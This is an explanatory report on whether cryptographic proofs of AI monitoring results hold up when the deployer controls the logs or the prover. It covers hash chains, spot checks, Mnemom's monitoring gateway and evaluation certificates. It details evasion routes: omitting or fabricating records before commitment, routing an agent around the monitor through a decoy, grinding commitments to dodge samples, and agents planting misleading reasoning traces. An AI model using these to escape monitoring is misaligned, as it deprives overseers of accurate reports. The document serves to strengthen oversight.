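# Can cryptographic proofs of monitoring results be trusted when the deployer controls the data or the prover?

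## What a proof of a monitoring result covers

A cryptographic proof of a monitoring result is a short piece of data that a company attaches to a report about its own AI system. For example, a company might report that its AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending email or running code, broke no company rule in March. The proof lets an outsider check that a stated computation on stated records gave that result, even if the records stay secret. The usual tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which the UN (2023) handbook on privacy-preserving computation traces to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff.

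The deployer is the company that runs the AI system and has an interest in the result. The measured system is the running system that the result describes. The prover is whoever produces the proof, often the deployer itself. The relying party is whoever checks the proof and acts on it, such as a customer, a regulator or an auditor.

Cryptographic proofs are appealing partly because of the problems with ordinary audits. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, list several: the audited company pays the auditor, someone may coerce the auditor, models keep changing while auditors remain expensive, and companies may not want to show a model even to an auditor. If anybody can check a proof, nobody has to rely on the auditor's honesty. But the proof is still based on records, and in many arrangements the deployer supplies them.

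### From the running system to the relying party

When an agent sends an email for a firm, software records the event, the recipient and the time. That record is an observation (in other settings it could be a model's reply or a sensor reading). Someone gathers a month of observations into a log, and the deployer computes a commitment, a short value that fixes the log without revealing it. A program then runs a check over the log, the prover produces a proof of that run, and the relying party verifies the proof and decides what to do.

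| Step | What happens | Who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured system | The agent acts | The deployer |
| Observation | Software notes one action | Whoever runs that software, by default the deployer |
| Record | Someone gathers the notes into a log | The deployer, unless another party keeps its own log |
| Commitment | A short value fixes the log | The deployer computes it; the relying party can insist on a delivery date |
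| Computation | A program runs the check | The deployer runs it; both sides can agree on the program beforehand |
| Proof | The prover shows that the program ran correctly | The deployer or its contractor |
| Decision | Someone verifies the proof and acts | The relying party |

Cryptography constrains the deployer from the commitment onwards. Before that, the deployer's control is often close to complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen frameworks for building agents and found the same arrangement in all of them: the harness, meaning the code that calls tools on the model's behalf, is the only writer of the record. (A language model did the reading for that audit. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last, but no human rechecked this property.)

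*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Data integrity means that the input came from the stated source. A system can have one without the other, and a proof of computation establishes only computational integrity.

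### Statement, witness and commitment

ZKProof (2018), a standardisation effort for the field, starts its definitions from a relation, a set of permissible pairs. Each pair has a public instance and a private witness, and a statement is the claim that a given instance has a witness in the relation. One simple relation covers a good deal of monitoring. In words:

> I know a log that matches this commitment and on which this check returns this result.

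The commitment c, the check and the result y are public. The witness is private and consists of the log L and a random string r. The pair belongs to the relation when both of these equations hold:

commit(L, r) = c

check(L) = y

A simple way to commit is to feed the log and the random string into a cryptographic hash function, which turns input of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the log, and binding, so that the deployer cannot later open c to a different log. Hiding requires the random string because, without it, someone could guess a short or predictable log and test the guess against c.

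Soundness means that a prover running in feasible time cannot get the relying party to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. Negligible here means below a bound that shrinks towards zero as the security parameter, typically 128 or 256, grows. Purists call a system an argument if its soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, and reserve "proof" for systems that are sound against any prover. The AI literature usually uses "proof" for both.

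The statement must say that the prover knows a log that hashes to c and passes the check. A hash maps long logs to short values, so such a string exists for practically any c, and proving only that it exists would be uninformative. Balan and colleagues give the example that anyone can prove SHA-256 maps two different 257-bit inputs to the same value, because there are more inputs than outputs, without knowing such a pair. Monitoring therefore needs knowledge soundness. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation defines it through an extractor, an algorithm that can recover the witness from any prover who convinces the relying party, with a success rate at least as high as the prover's own. Knowledge soundness and binding together tie the deployer to one particular log.

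Zero knowledge means that the relying party learns nothing about the log beyond the truth of the statement. That protects customers' data and trade secrets, but it also stops the relying party from reading the log and noticing something odd. This loss may be smaller than it sounds, because readers miss many careful alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 agent records and asked readers whether each record they saw had been altered. One of the better model readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

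Proof systems work on an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, so somebody has to translate the check into that form. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes the traditional method of writing circuits by hand as laborious and error-prone. Soundness holds for the circuit, so if the circuit differs from the check that both sides intended, the relying party receives a sound proof of the wrong statement.

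### What soundness leaves out

Soundness means that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, even if it runs modified software on its own machines and has every incentive to lie. This is convenient for monitoring because the deployer can run the prover without anyone having to trust the deployer in that role.

The definition places no comparable demand on the witness, which can be any string that satisfies the relation. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) explains that in the commit-and-prove pattern, only the prover supplies the private input. Suppose a deployer writes a script that invents a month of harmless emails, then commits to the output and proves that this fabricated log contains no violations. The log matches the commitment, the check returns zero, and the prover knows the log, so nobody has cheated in the cryptographer's sense. The proof verifies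 just as an honest deployer's would.

The same gap appears wherever people attach proofs or ledgers to AI. Balan and colleagues observe that a proof of honest training only confirms "that there exists such a model"; the provider still has to convince users that it is serving them that model. Allen and colleagues make the point about blockchains, public ledgers where anyone can add entries and nobody can erase them. If a classifier submits a wrong label, the blockchain preserves the error permanently.

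So a relying party who receives a valid proof may believe it has five things, of which it has two.

| Property | Meaning | Does a proof supply it by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The records really came from the measured system | No |
| Completeness of the record | Nobody left out a relevant observation before the commitment | No |
| Integrity since commitment | The log behind the proof is the log behind the commitment | Yes, from the moment the relying party holds the commitment |
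| Correct computation | The check, run on that log, returns the stated result | Yes, if the circuit matches the check |
| Relevance | The check bears on the claim that people draw from it | No |

The timing in the integrity row matters because a deployer that sends the commitment with the proof at the end of the month has had the whole month to edit the log. Sending a commitment every hour reduces that time to an hour.

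Authenticity and completeness can fail independently, and financial auditors have long tested them separately. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows the distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard in which occurrence means that the recorded events happened and completeness means that the books contain every event. Authenticity needs support from outside the proof, for instance from a signed source (one that signs each answer with its own key) or from a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can issue a remote attestation, which is a signed report of the software it is running.

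Even when a log has no flaws, a proof about it can be irrelevant to the deployer's claim. In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. One email in the agent's log carries a confirmation click from the chat interface, but the server that issues permissions holds no permission for it, and the firm's own policy requires one. The firm could truthfully prove that the log entry contains a confirmation, but this would not support its claim about approval. Zhao proposes specifying four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period in scope, the records and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. A claim like "our agent is safe" does not meet this requirement, with or without a proof.

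### An invented example: 10,000 actions, 40 violations

In a hypothetical month, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 40 of which violate the deployer's policy. The deployer leaves those 40 out and commits to a log of the other 9,960. It then runs the agreed check and publishes a proof of "no violations in this log".

The proof is valid and the statement is true, but the log is incomplete. The real violation rate is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, so anyone who reads the result as 0% is wrong. Every entry in the log is authentic, nobody has changed the log since the commitment, and the check was sensible and ran correctly.

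A relying party cannot detect such an omission from the deployer's material alone, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose that in another month the agent took only 9,960 actions, all of them clean. The log, commitment and proof could be the same in both months, so a rule that reads only these must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" is wrong for one month and "contradicted" is wrong for the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains on the submitted entries do not help, and neither does a checkpoint of those entries that an independent party holds. The result holds even under Zhao's assumption, favorable to the deployer, that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them.

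Refuting a claim that the policy was followed is much easier than supporting it. If the policy requires a permission for each action, the claim is refuted by one genuine action that has no permission in a complete list of permissions, no matter how many other records are missing.

A count from a source outside the deployer's control could also reveal missing entries. Suppose the proof makes public that the log has 9,960 entries, and a mail gateway the deployer doesn't control counted 10,000 emails from the agent's account. Then 40 emails are missing from the log. The count alone would not show that the missing emails were violations, or even that the agent sent them. In Zhao's case, a gateway shows four emails from the agent's account but the signed log has only three, and whether the agent sent the fourth is undecidable because a person may have used the same account.

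### Hash chains and Merkle trees

People often propose tamper-evident logs to address concerns about missing records. The techniques are old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked hashing to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, the public register of website certificates, uses tree-shaped logs at internet scale.

In a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it. Write e_i for entry i and H for the hash function:

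h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, e_i)

with a fixed starting value h_0. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, builds its audit log this way. Its verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, and it can tell a gap in the numbering from a wrong predecessor or an altered row. If someone deletes entry 5,000 from a finished log, entry 5,001 still carries a hash that no longer matches the entry in front of it.

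A Merkle tree hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one value remains. This value, the root, can serve as the commitment. To show that a particular email is in a log of 9,960 entries, the deployer provides that entry and at most 14 hashes (2^14 is the first power of two above 9,960), and the relying party recomputes the path up to the root. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, which exposes any deletion between two published roots.

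These structures detect tampering by outsiders very well. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 100 attempts at each of five kinds of tampering, including deletion, reordering and forgery, on ten-entry logs. The verifier caught all 500. But that chain used a secret key the attacker lacked, and a deployer usually has its own keys. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI-driven genome design, acknowledges that someone who controls both the log and the verifier can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. They can also cut off the end, because every prefix of a valid chain is also valid. To detect either change, a second party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

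Such an outside anchor makes it possible to detect entries that are deleted later, but not events that were never recorded. The hashes are computed from entries, so an action with no entry doesn't affect them. In the invented example, the deployer drops the 40 violations before they reach the chain and numbers the rest from 1 to 9,960, without a gap.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain and made the harness write false records as it ran: in 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Records can also be incomplete without bad faith. In one of their test sets, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, another widely used harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. When a model sends several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects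 the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal of its design.

Numbering entries can expose omissions if the deployer cannot bypass or control whatever assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing witnesses at points every action must pass through, such as tool calls and messages between agents. Each witness numbers the actions that pass through it, so a dropped entry leaves a gap. *HANSARD* explicitly assumes that every channel has a witness.

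A second record helps in a similar way. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded the traffic between the harness and the model. By comparing it with the harness's own record in both directions, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. The researchers ran this ledger themselves, however, and a deployer that runs both the harness and the ledger can falsify both records.

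### Spot checks

A relying party with some independent access to the facts can test log entries at random. Suppose a share f of the entries in the committed log is false. The relying party draws m entries and compares each with an outside source, say the recipient's own copy of the email. A single draw misses the false entries with probability 1 − f. All m draws miss with probability (1 − f)^m, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

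1 − (1 − f)^m

This treats the draws as independent. Sampling without repeats does slightly better.

In a variant of the invented example, the deployer keeps all 10,000 actions in the log but rewrites the 40 violations as harmless ones. The share of false entries, f, is now 0.004. A hundred draws find a false entry about 33% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes 748 draws, and 99% takes 1,149. The number of draws needed depends on f and hardly at all on the length of the log, so finding a small amount of cheating takes many draws even in a short log.

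In the original version, the log has 9,960 entries, all true, so f is zero and the formula gives zero for every m. To catch an omission, the relying party has to sample actions from an independent list and look each one up in the log. On that list, 40 of the 10,000 actions have no entry, so f is again 0.004 and the same numbers apply. Zhao notes that financial auditors test completeness this way, by tracing from outside sources into the books.

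The formula holds only if a cheating deployer can neither choose the sample nor predict it. If it could choose, it would pick only true entries, and if it knew the sample before committing, it would make only those entries true. The deployer must therefore commit to the entries before the sample is drawn, the randomness must come from a source it cannot influence, and a refusal to open a drawn entry must count as a failure.

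Computing the sample from a hash of the commitment saves a round of messages, but it lets the deployer retry in private. Each time the deployer changes the random string r, the commitment changes and so does the sample, so the deployer can keep trying until the sample misses every false entry. At 100 draws the doctored log passes about two times in three, so one or two attempts are usually enough. At 1,149 draws it takes about a hundred attempts on average, which still requires almost no computing time.

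## Mnemom: proving that a monitor applied its rules to an AI agent

In the invented example, the deployer kept the log, ran the check and produced the proof. Mnemom, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, takes over all three jobs. Its service analyses an agent's reasoning while the agent works, issues verdicts on it, and backs some of them with a zero-knowledge proof. In *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*, a company post of 20 February 2026, Garden acknowledges that customers now have to trust that the monitor computed its verdicts honestly and did not rewrite the history. Mnemom offers the proofs to remove that need for trust. Nearly all public information about the service comes from the company, including every figure for cost, speed and accuracy.

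### From reasoning trace to verdict

Monitoring starts with an Alignment Card, a file that lists what the agent may and may not do, when it must turn to a human, and which values it should follow. *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a post by Garden from three days later, describes the card of a customer-support agent that may read tickets and draft responses but may not access payment data or issue refunds.

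The deployer has considerable influence over this standard. According to Drio's *Mnemom*, a June 2026 registry entry for the company's tools, users can publish or replace an agent's card, and Mnemom's server merges it with rules for the team, the organisation and the platform. A lenient card makes "clear" verdicts easy to get. But each certificate contains a hash of the card, so a relying party with its own copy can confirm which version applied.

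The deployer connects an agent by changing one environment variable, which sends the agent's requests to its language model through Mnemom's gateway. As the model's response streams back, the gateway sends one copy to the agent immediately and another to analysis. Mnemom analyses the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but not the answer.

A separate language model, the analysis model, compares the trace with the card and writes structured observations. Each observation describes a concern briefly and gives its category and severity. In Garden's example, the category is "value misalignment", the severity is high, and the description is that the agent considered using the payments interface, which its card forbids.

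A small program then maps the observations to one of three verdicts: "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation". It uses thresholds, category weights and rules for escalating by severity. The same observations always give the same verdict, and the program finishes in milliseconds.

The proof covers only this last program. Mnemom runs the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that ordinary compiled code ran correctly, so nobody has to write a circuit for the rules by hand. According to Garden, the program ignores the existing verdict and derives a new one from the concerns. The run takes about 10,000 processor cycles, and the proof takes less than a second.

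Garden puts the price at about $0.005 a proof, against an estimated $1,000 to $10,000 or more for proving the output of a full language model. (The post calls this a difference of more than six orders of magnitude. The quoted prices differ by a factor of 200,000 to 2 million, so that is true only at the upper end.)

Because the gateway does not hold the response back, an agent may act before the monitor reaches a verdict. In the company's own adversarial tests, which Garden reported on 10 March 2026, the analysis took 13.8 seconds on average, and an agent can send an email in much less time. Mnemom, however, describes the product on its GitHub page as analysing what an agent thinks before it acts. The gateway can block later requests and automatically pause an agent after a set number of consecutive violations.

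### The four layers

Mnemom calls each analysed piece of reasoning a checkpoint and issues a certificate for it. Garden describes four layers of evidence in the certificate.

| Layer | What it covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verdict, agent, time, and hashes of the trace and other inputs | A holder of the analysis service's key signed this verdict, and nobody has changed it since |
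| Hash chain | The checkpoints of one session, in order | Nobody has altered or reordered them, if an outsider holds a later hash |
| Merkle tree | All recorded checkpoints of one agent | This checkpoint is in the tree with this root |
| Verdict proof | The rules that turn observations into a verdict | The prover knows observations for which the rules give this verdict |

Like other tamper-evident logs, the first three layers protect less against whoever holds the keys. Garden notes that inserting a checkpoint into the chain would invalidate the later signatures, but Mnemom has the signing key and could replace them.

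Each session's chain also starts with the word "genesis" in place of an earlier hash, so removing a whole session breaks no other chain. Only the Merkle tree, which spans an agent's sessions, could expose the removal.

Under the heading "Nothing Was Deleted", Garden says that deleting an entry from that tree would change the root and break existing inclusion proofs. However, only someone who had kept an old root or proof could notice the change. Garden also acknowledges that Mnemom itself publishes the root, so a compromised operator could publish a different one, and suggests that regular entries on a blockchain could close this gap in future. In a post of 4 March 2026, Mnemom reported publishing agents' trust scores on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum, but publishing a score does not prevent the root of the underlying tree from being changed.

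Garden compares the design to Certificate Transparency, but lists no public API call for proving that the new tree contains the old one. The four calls in the post are for a certificate, a verification, the current root and an inclusion proof. A customer can work around this by keeping every certificate and later requesting new inclusion proofs.

A smaller issue is that the root of Mnemom's tree doesn't determine the number of checkpoints. When a level has an odd number of nodes, Mnemom duplicates the last one, so a tree with checkpoints a, b and c has the same root as a tree with a, b, c and c. The certificate also gives the tree's size, and a relying party should check the root and size together.

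How much of this evidence a relying party uses depends on the tool. Drio's June registry entry includes a call that checks an agent's trust rating and returns a Merkle root, a field marking the hash chain as valid, and a pointer to the signed certificate. The entry warns that this is not a signature check, and it does not mention zero-knowledge proofs. A relying party who reads only that field trusts Mnemom for the result, but can fetch the certificates and recompute the hashes instead.

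### Correct rules, false observations

Let T be the reasoning trace, A the Alignment Card, M the analysis model and O its observations. Let R be the verdict rules, p their parameters and v the verdict. The service then works in two stages:

O = M(T, A)

v = R(O, p)

The proof covers the second equation and leaves the first on trust.

Suppose the support agent's trace shows it preparing to open payment data, and someone at Mnemom wants to hide this to avoid upsetting the customer. If they change the verdict to "clear" but leave the observation in place, the prover cannot produce a matching proof, because the rules still give "boundary violation". But they could just as easily delete the observation, in which case the rules give "clear" and the proof verifies.

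An honest mistake by the analysis model has the same effect. Garden says that the proof does not show that the observations are correct, and that the model may miss a subtle violation, misjudge its severity or report a problem that does not exist. The post compares the proof to evidence that an auditor followed the stated method, which does not show that the method catches every issue. These caveats are fair, but they cover only errors by the model, not the possibility that the vendor invents or deletes observations.

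Proving the analysis model's run as well would close part of the gap. It would tie the observations to a particular trace and card, so nobody could make them up, but the proof would still be valid if the model misread the trace. Garden argues in one place that such a proof "wouldn't tell you much", because it would show only that the model produced the output, and in another that it would close the gap.

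It is also unclear which observations the existing proof covers. In Garden's description, the observations, the hashes of the inputs and the rule parameters all enter the program as private inputs. The certificate lists hashes of the trace, the card, the declared values and the context window, but no hash of the observations. The program's public output goes into a field called the journal, but the post does not specify what that field contains.

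Anyone who plans to rely on these certificates should look at the journal first. Without a hash of the observations in it, the proof would show only that Mnemom knows some observations that lead to "clear", and an empty list would presumably do. Without the parameters in it, Mnemom could choose a threshold that no concern ever reaches.

A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the observations would reveal private details of a customer's business, which seems likely for a support agent that handles complaints and bills. If the observations are not secret, the relying party does not need the proof, because Mnemom could publish the observations and the rules, and anyone could rerun the rules in milliseconds.

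Within these limits, the proof constrains a monitoring vendor in ways that an ordinary log does not. Mnemom sells its plans to companies that run agents, and a company with a bad verdict has a reason to ask for a better one. If Mnemom has already given the certificate to an outsider, it cannot quietly replace the verdict. If an employee edits only the verdict field in the database, no proof will match the edited record. Mnemom also cannot apply more lenient rules to a favored customer without changing the program or its parameters, which relying parties could notice if the certificates make both public.

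However, the service officially allows some verdicts to be changed. In a 2 March 2026 post, Garden describes a developer who gives an agent a new tool and forgets to update the agent's card. The agent uses the tool, Mnemom records violations, and the agent's score falls. The company's newer system can reclassify these violations as configuration errors, exclude them from the score and reissue the affected proofs. By default, it also gives an unknown tool a 24-hour grace period before reporting a violation.

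That is reasonable, since a forgotten line in a file is not misconduct by the agent. But it means that the original and revised classifications can both have valid proofs, and neither proof can show whether the new tool was a harmless addition or something the agent should never have had. A relying party would want to know who requested the change and whether the old certificate is still available.

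### Which prover, and who has checked it

Mnemom has named two proof systems in its posts. Garden named RISC Zero on 20 February 2026 and SP1, a rival zkVM from Succinct, on 23 February. Mnemom's posts of 2, 4 and 10 March also name SP1.

The browser verifier in the first post is built for RISC Zero proofs, so it cannot check SP1 proofs. The company's headline figures also come from different systems. Garden gave the price of half a cent for RISC Zero and the proving time of under a second for SP1.

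With either system, the relying party must know which program the proof is about, because a program that always returns "clear" could also produce valid proofs. That program would have a different identifier. RISC Zero's identifier is an image ID, a short value computed from the program's code, and SP1's is a verification key. Garden says the source code of Mnemom's program is open, which would let an outsider compile it and compare the identifiers.

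The program can also contain mistakes. Baird's *SP1 and zkVMs* gives auditors of such programs a checklist that covers input validation, arithmetic overflow and the handling of verification keys. Overflow happens when a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. If that happened while Mnemom's program added up severity weights, an agent with many serious concerns could receive a low total, and the proof would show only that the program had computed that total as written.

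Outside security researchers have examined SP1 through Code4rena, a platform where they compete to find flaws. The *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (Code4rena, 2026) lists seven numbered findings, four of which concern crashes, stalls or denial of service. In the finding most relevant to soundness, the verifiers for two compact proof formats, PLONK and Groth16, accepted proofs with an untrusted root for the keys used in combining partial proofs. Mnemom's posts refer to STARK proofs, a different format, so the flaw may never have affected its certificates.

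No independent assessment of Mnemom's own pipeline appears to be public. A review of SP1 is not a substitute, because it doesn't cover Mnemom's verdict rules or the accuracy of its analysis model. According to Drio, Mnemom publishes a signed list of known limitations, though the list may be empty. The signature shows only that Mnemom wrote the list.

### The 10% sample

Mnemom proves every "boundary violation" verdict and a random 10% of all others. In the earlier hypothetical month of 10,000 actions and 40 violations, assuming one checkpoint per action and no mistakes in the analysis, Mnemom would produce 40 proofs for the violations and about 996 for the rest. At half a cent each, they would cost about $5.18. Proving all 10,000 verdicts would cost $50, so a high-stakes customer seems to have little reason to settle for the sample.

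The sampling is weakest for the errors a relying party has most reason to fear, which are violations that Mnemom wrongly records as "clear". Because the recorded verdict determines the sampling rate, each of these records has only a 10% chance of being sampled. With n such records, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9^n.

| Violations wrongly recorded as "clear" | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
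|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 29 | 95% |
| 40 | 98.5% |

Mnemom always proves violation verdicts, which it has the least reason to fake because few paying customers want extra violations on their record. These proofs protect an agent's owner from a violation verdict that does not follow from the observations, but they do not help a relying party who worries about violations missing from the record.

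The percentages in the table also overstate the chance of detecting a false record, because they give only the chance of sampling one. If someone changed the verdict but not the observations, the program will derive a different verdict and expose the change. If the observations are false, the proof will succeed, so the false record will go undetected even at a 100% sampling rate.

Garden points out that Mnemom chooses which checkpoints to prove after the analysis has finished, so the analysis pipeline has no advance information about which ones will be proved. This is a good internal control that would deter a rogue employee on the analysis side, provided that someone else runs the prover. It does not constrain the company, because Mnemom draws the sample and sees the results first. If the sample included an embarrassing record, the company could leave out the proof, and the record would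 look like the other "clear" verdicts that have none.

The spot-check safeguards described earlier would fix this. For example, relying parties could draw the sample themselves after Mnemom has committed to its checkpoints.

### Who runs the gateway

So far Mnemom has run the gateway, but customers can also run the analysis themselves. Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol*, a Python library, takes the reasoning text, the card and the agent's name from the customer's own program. The customer also specifies the analysis model and the web address used to reach it.

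| Question | Mnemom's hosted gateway | Library on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who captures the trace? | Mnemom, from passing traffic | The customer's program |
| Who picks the analysis model? | Mnemom | The customer |
| Who holds the signing key? | Mnemom's analysis service | The customer, if it also runs the service that signs |
| Who routes the traffic? | The customer | The customer |
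| Who can leave an agent out? | The customer, by not routing it; Mnemom, by not recording it | The customer |

The hosted gateway is better than a log that the deployer keeps, because Mnemom copies the agent's reasoning as it passes through and the deployer cannot edit that copy later. The deployer can also partly check Mnemom by hashing the text it received and comparing the result with the hash in the certificate. A third party usually can't do this because it has no copy of the text. The certificate also contains nothing from the company that provides the agent's model.

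The deployer still decides which traffic the gateway gets. To fake a clean month, it can send a harmless decoy agent through Mnemom while the real agent connects directly to its model. The only extra cost would be the decoy's model fees. Or, more simply, it can route ordinary work through the gateway and keep risky tasks off it. Either way, every certificate would be genuine and the chains would have no gaps, as in the invented example.

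Garden gives trace completeness a weight of only 10% in Mnemom's trust score, compared with 40% for the share of checkpoints without integrity problems. A gateway also cannot easily tell how many requests bypassed it. The model provider's count of billed requests would be more useful, like the mail gateway's count of emails in the invented example, unless the deployer used a second account that nobody knew about.

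A customer that runs the library itself also controls the observations. It can pass in reasoning that the agent never produced, or point the web address to a server that reports no concerns regardless of the text. The Python example in the library's documentation ends with a verdict and involves no signing key. If the customer adds its own signing and proving, it controls the records, the check and the prover, so a relying party faces the same problem as with the deployer in the invented example. The library can still be useful to a firm that wants to watch its own agents, because such a firm has little reason to deceive itself.

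### Reasoning traces as observations

Even an honest vendor with complete traffic sees only what the agent's model wrote while reasoning, which may not match what the agent did. In Garden's example, the support agent receives a "boundary violation" because it considered using the payments interface, though it may then have decided against it. An agent could also open payment data without mentioning it in the trace. The number of boundary violations can therefore be higher or lower than the number of forbidden actions.

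Mnemom tests its analysis against misleading traces in an "arena", where fifteen adversarial agents continuously try to get past it. On 10 March 2026, Garden reported more than 3,200 attempts and an overall detection rate of 91.8%, with large differences between types of attack.

| Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Plausible but misleading reasoning | 87.7% |
| Gradual drift over many turns | 93.4% |
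| Minimal reasoning, or behavior split across sessions | 81.6% |
| Manipulated context, timestamps or session data | 71.9% |
| Declared values that differ from actual behavior | 83.9% |
| Attempts to get round policy limits | 100% |

The monitor missed about one in eight misleading traces. When the analysis misses an attack completely, its observations contain no concern and the verdict should be "clear", so a proof of that verdict would verify. The manipulated-context attacks, which were the most successful, target the analysis model directly, so the attacker corrupts the observations without changing the verdict rules or the prover.

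These numbers probably overstate how well the system works. Mnemom supplied the attackers and defined what counted as detection, and the post gives no false alarm rate, so a monitor that flagged almost everything would also score well. Detection was roughly 40% when the arena opened and passed 90% on the third day, as the company patched the weaknesses that the attackers found. The 40% figure may be a better guide to how the system would handle new attacks.

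Deployers can also weaken the monitor's observations without deceiving anyone. They choose the model and its settings, and Garden acknowledges that there is nothing to analyse if an agent does not reason visibly. If a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the gateway analyses the summary.

The arena tests whether the analysis detects deception that an attacker planted. It does not measure how often an ordinary trace leaves out something that influenced the agent. A tester could measure this by giving a purchasing agent the same task twice, once with a note that the manager prefers a certain supplier. If the note changes the agent's choice and the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out a cause of the action. Garden's arena post reports no experiment of this kind, so it gives no basis for treating a trace as a full account of why an agent acted.

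Mnemom has begun to check more than an agent's reasoning. The policy engine that Garden described on 2 March compares the names of an agent's tools with the agent's card, and can reject a request that includes a forbidden tool. Tool names are closer to actions than reasoning is, but an agent with a permitted email tool can still send the wrong email. To detect that, a relying party needs the email itself or a record of it from the mail server.

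## Evaluation certificates: when a proven test score holds for the deployed model

Mnemom's proof covers only what happens after the analysis model has finished, so whoever runs that model can make up its findings. An evaluation certificate covers the model's run as well. The deployer runs its model on a set of test questions and publishes the score, with a proof that one particular set of secret weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produced the answers. This prevents the deployer from inventing answers, but it may know the questions in advance, and its customers care about cases that were not on the test.

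*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the idea as a complete system, with working code for models in a common file format. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages.) South, Camuto and colleagues worried, among other things, that a deployer could test one model and serve another. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. A vendor could tune a model for safety, report the safety results, and then serve the untuned version because it performs better at other things.

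### From a test set to a proven score

The deployer first converts the model into an arithmetic circuit, which also computes H(W), a hash of the weights W. This hash serves as the commitment. For each test input x, the deployer runs the model in the ordinary way, gets an output y, and then proves this statement:

> I know weights that match this hash, and with these weights the model turns x into y.

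The hash, x and y are public, and the weights are the witness. Every proof must use the same hash, so the deployer cannot answer the easy questions with one model and the hard ones with another. The relying party compares each y with the correct answer and computes the score.

Publishing all the individual proofs reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues therefore describe another circuit that checks the individual proofs and reveals only the final score. But without the full set of answers, the public can't run checks that nobody planned. For example, a face recognition model's overall accuracy can hide much better results on white and male faces, and an auditor who has only the overall figure cannot look for the difference.

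The test set could also stay secret, but South and colleagues point out that such results are "information-free in a vacuum", since a proven score of 97% might come from trivial questions.

Proving a model's output takes far longer than running the model. In one set of measurements, one output of a small image classifier took 3.1 seconds to prove, and one token (a word or part of a word) from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes. Checking either proof took less than three seconds. Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger language models, including DeepSeek-V3 in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), but these proofs require a lot of computation.

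### Checking the model behind a reply

A certificate doesn't help customers whose answers come from a different model, so South and colleagues let users challenge individual replies. Suppose an insurer uses a certified model to decide claims, and a customer submits a claim x* and receives the decision y*. If the customer challenges the decision, the insurer must prove that weights with the certified hash produce y* from x*. An insurer that swapped the model cannot do this if the certified model would have decided differently.

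The insurer can send the decision at once and the proof later, an approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". They acknowledge that this slightly weakens the guarantee. A later proof shows that the insurer has a certified model that gives y* for x*, but not that the insurer used that model to make the decision. The insurer could have used a substitute that takes less compute, and the proof would still pass whenever both models give the same output. The harm is limited, because in those cases the customer got the decision that the certified model would have given.

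Random challenges can therefore detect a substitute model only on claims where it disagrees with the certified model. If the two disagree on 1% of claims, the earlier spot-check formula gives 299 challenges for a 95% chance of hitting at least one such claim. Few customers would pay for that many proofs without an incentive. South and colleagues suggest rewarding users whose challenge exposes a mismatch.

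A challenge could fail for practical reasons. The customer needs evidence of the original decision, such as the insurer's signature on it, or the insurer can dispute what the decision was. Converting a model into a circuit also involves rounding, which can shift outputs by a few percent, so both sides have to agree on how closely the outputs must match. Models that pick their words partly at random are even harder to challenge, because the same question can get different replies.

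The hash H(W) fixes only the model, so it also leaves the rest of the AI system unchecked. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on certificates, distinguishes a model from a system, which adds components such as interfaces, data processing and safety mechanisms. A deployer could keep the certified weights, remove the safety filter and still pass every challenge.

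### A score on known questions

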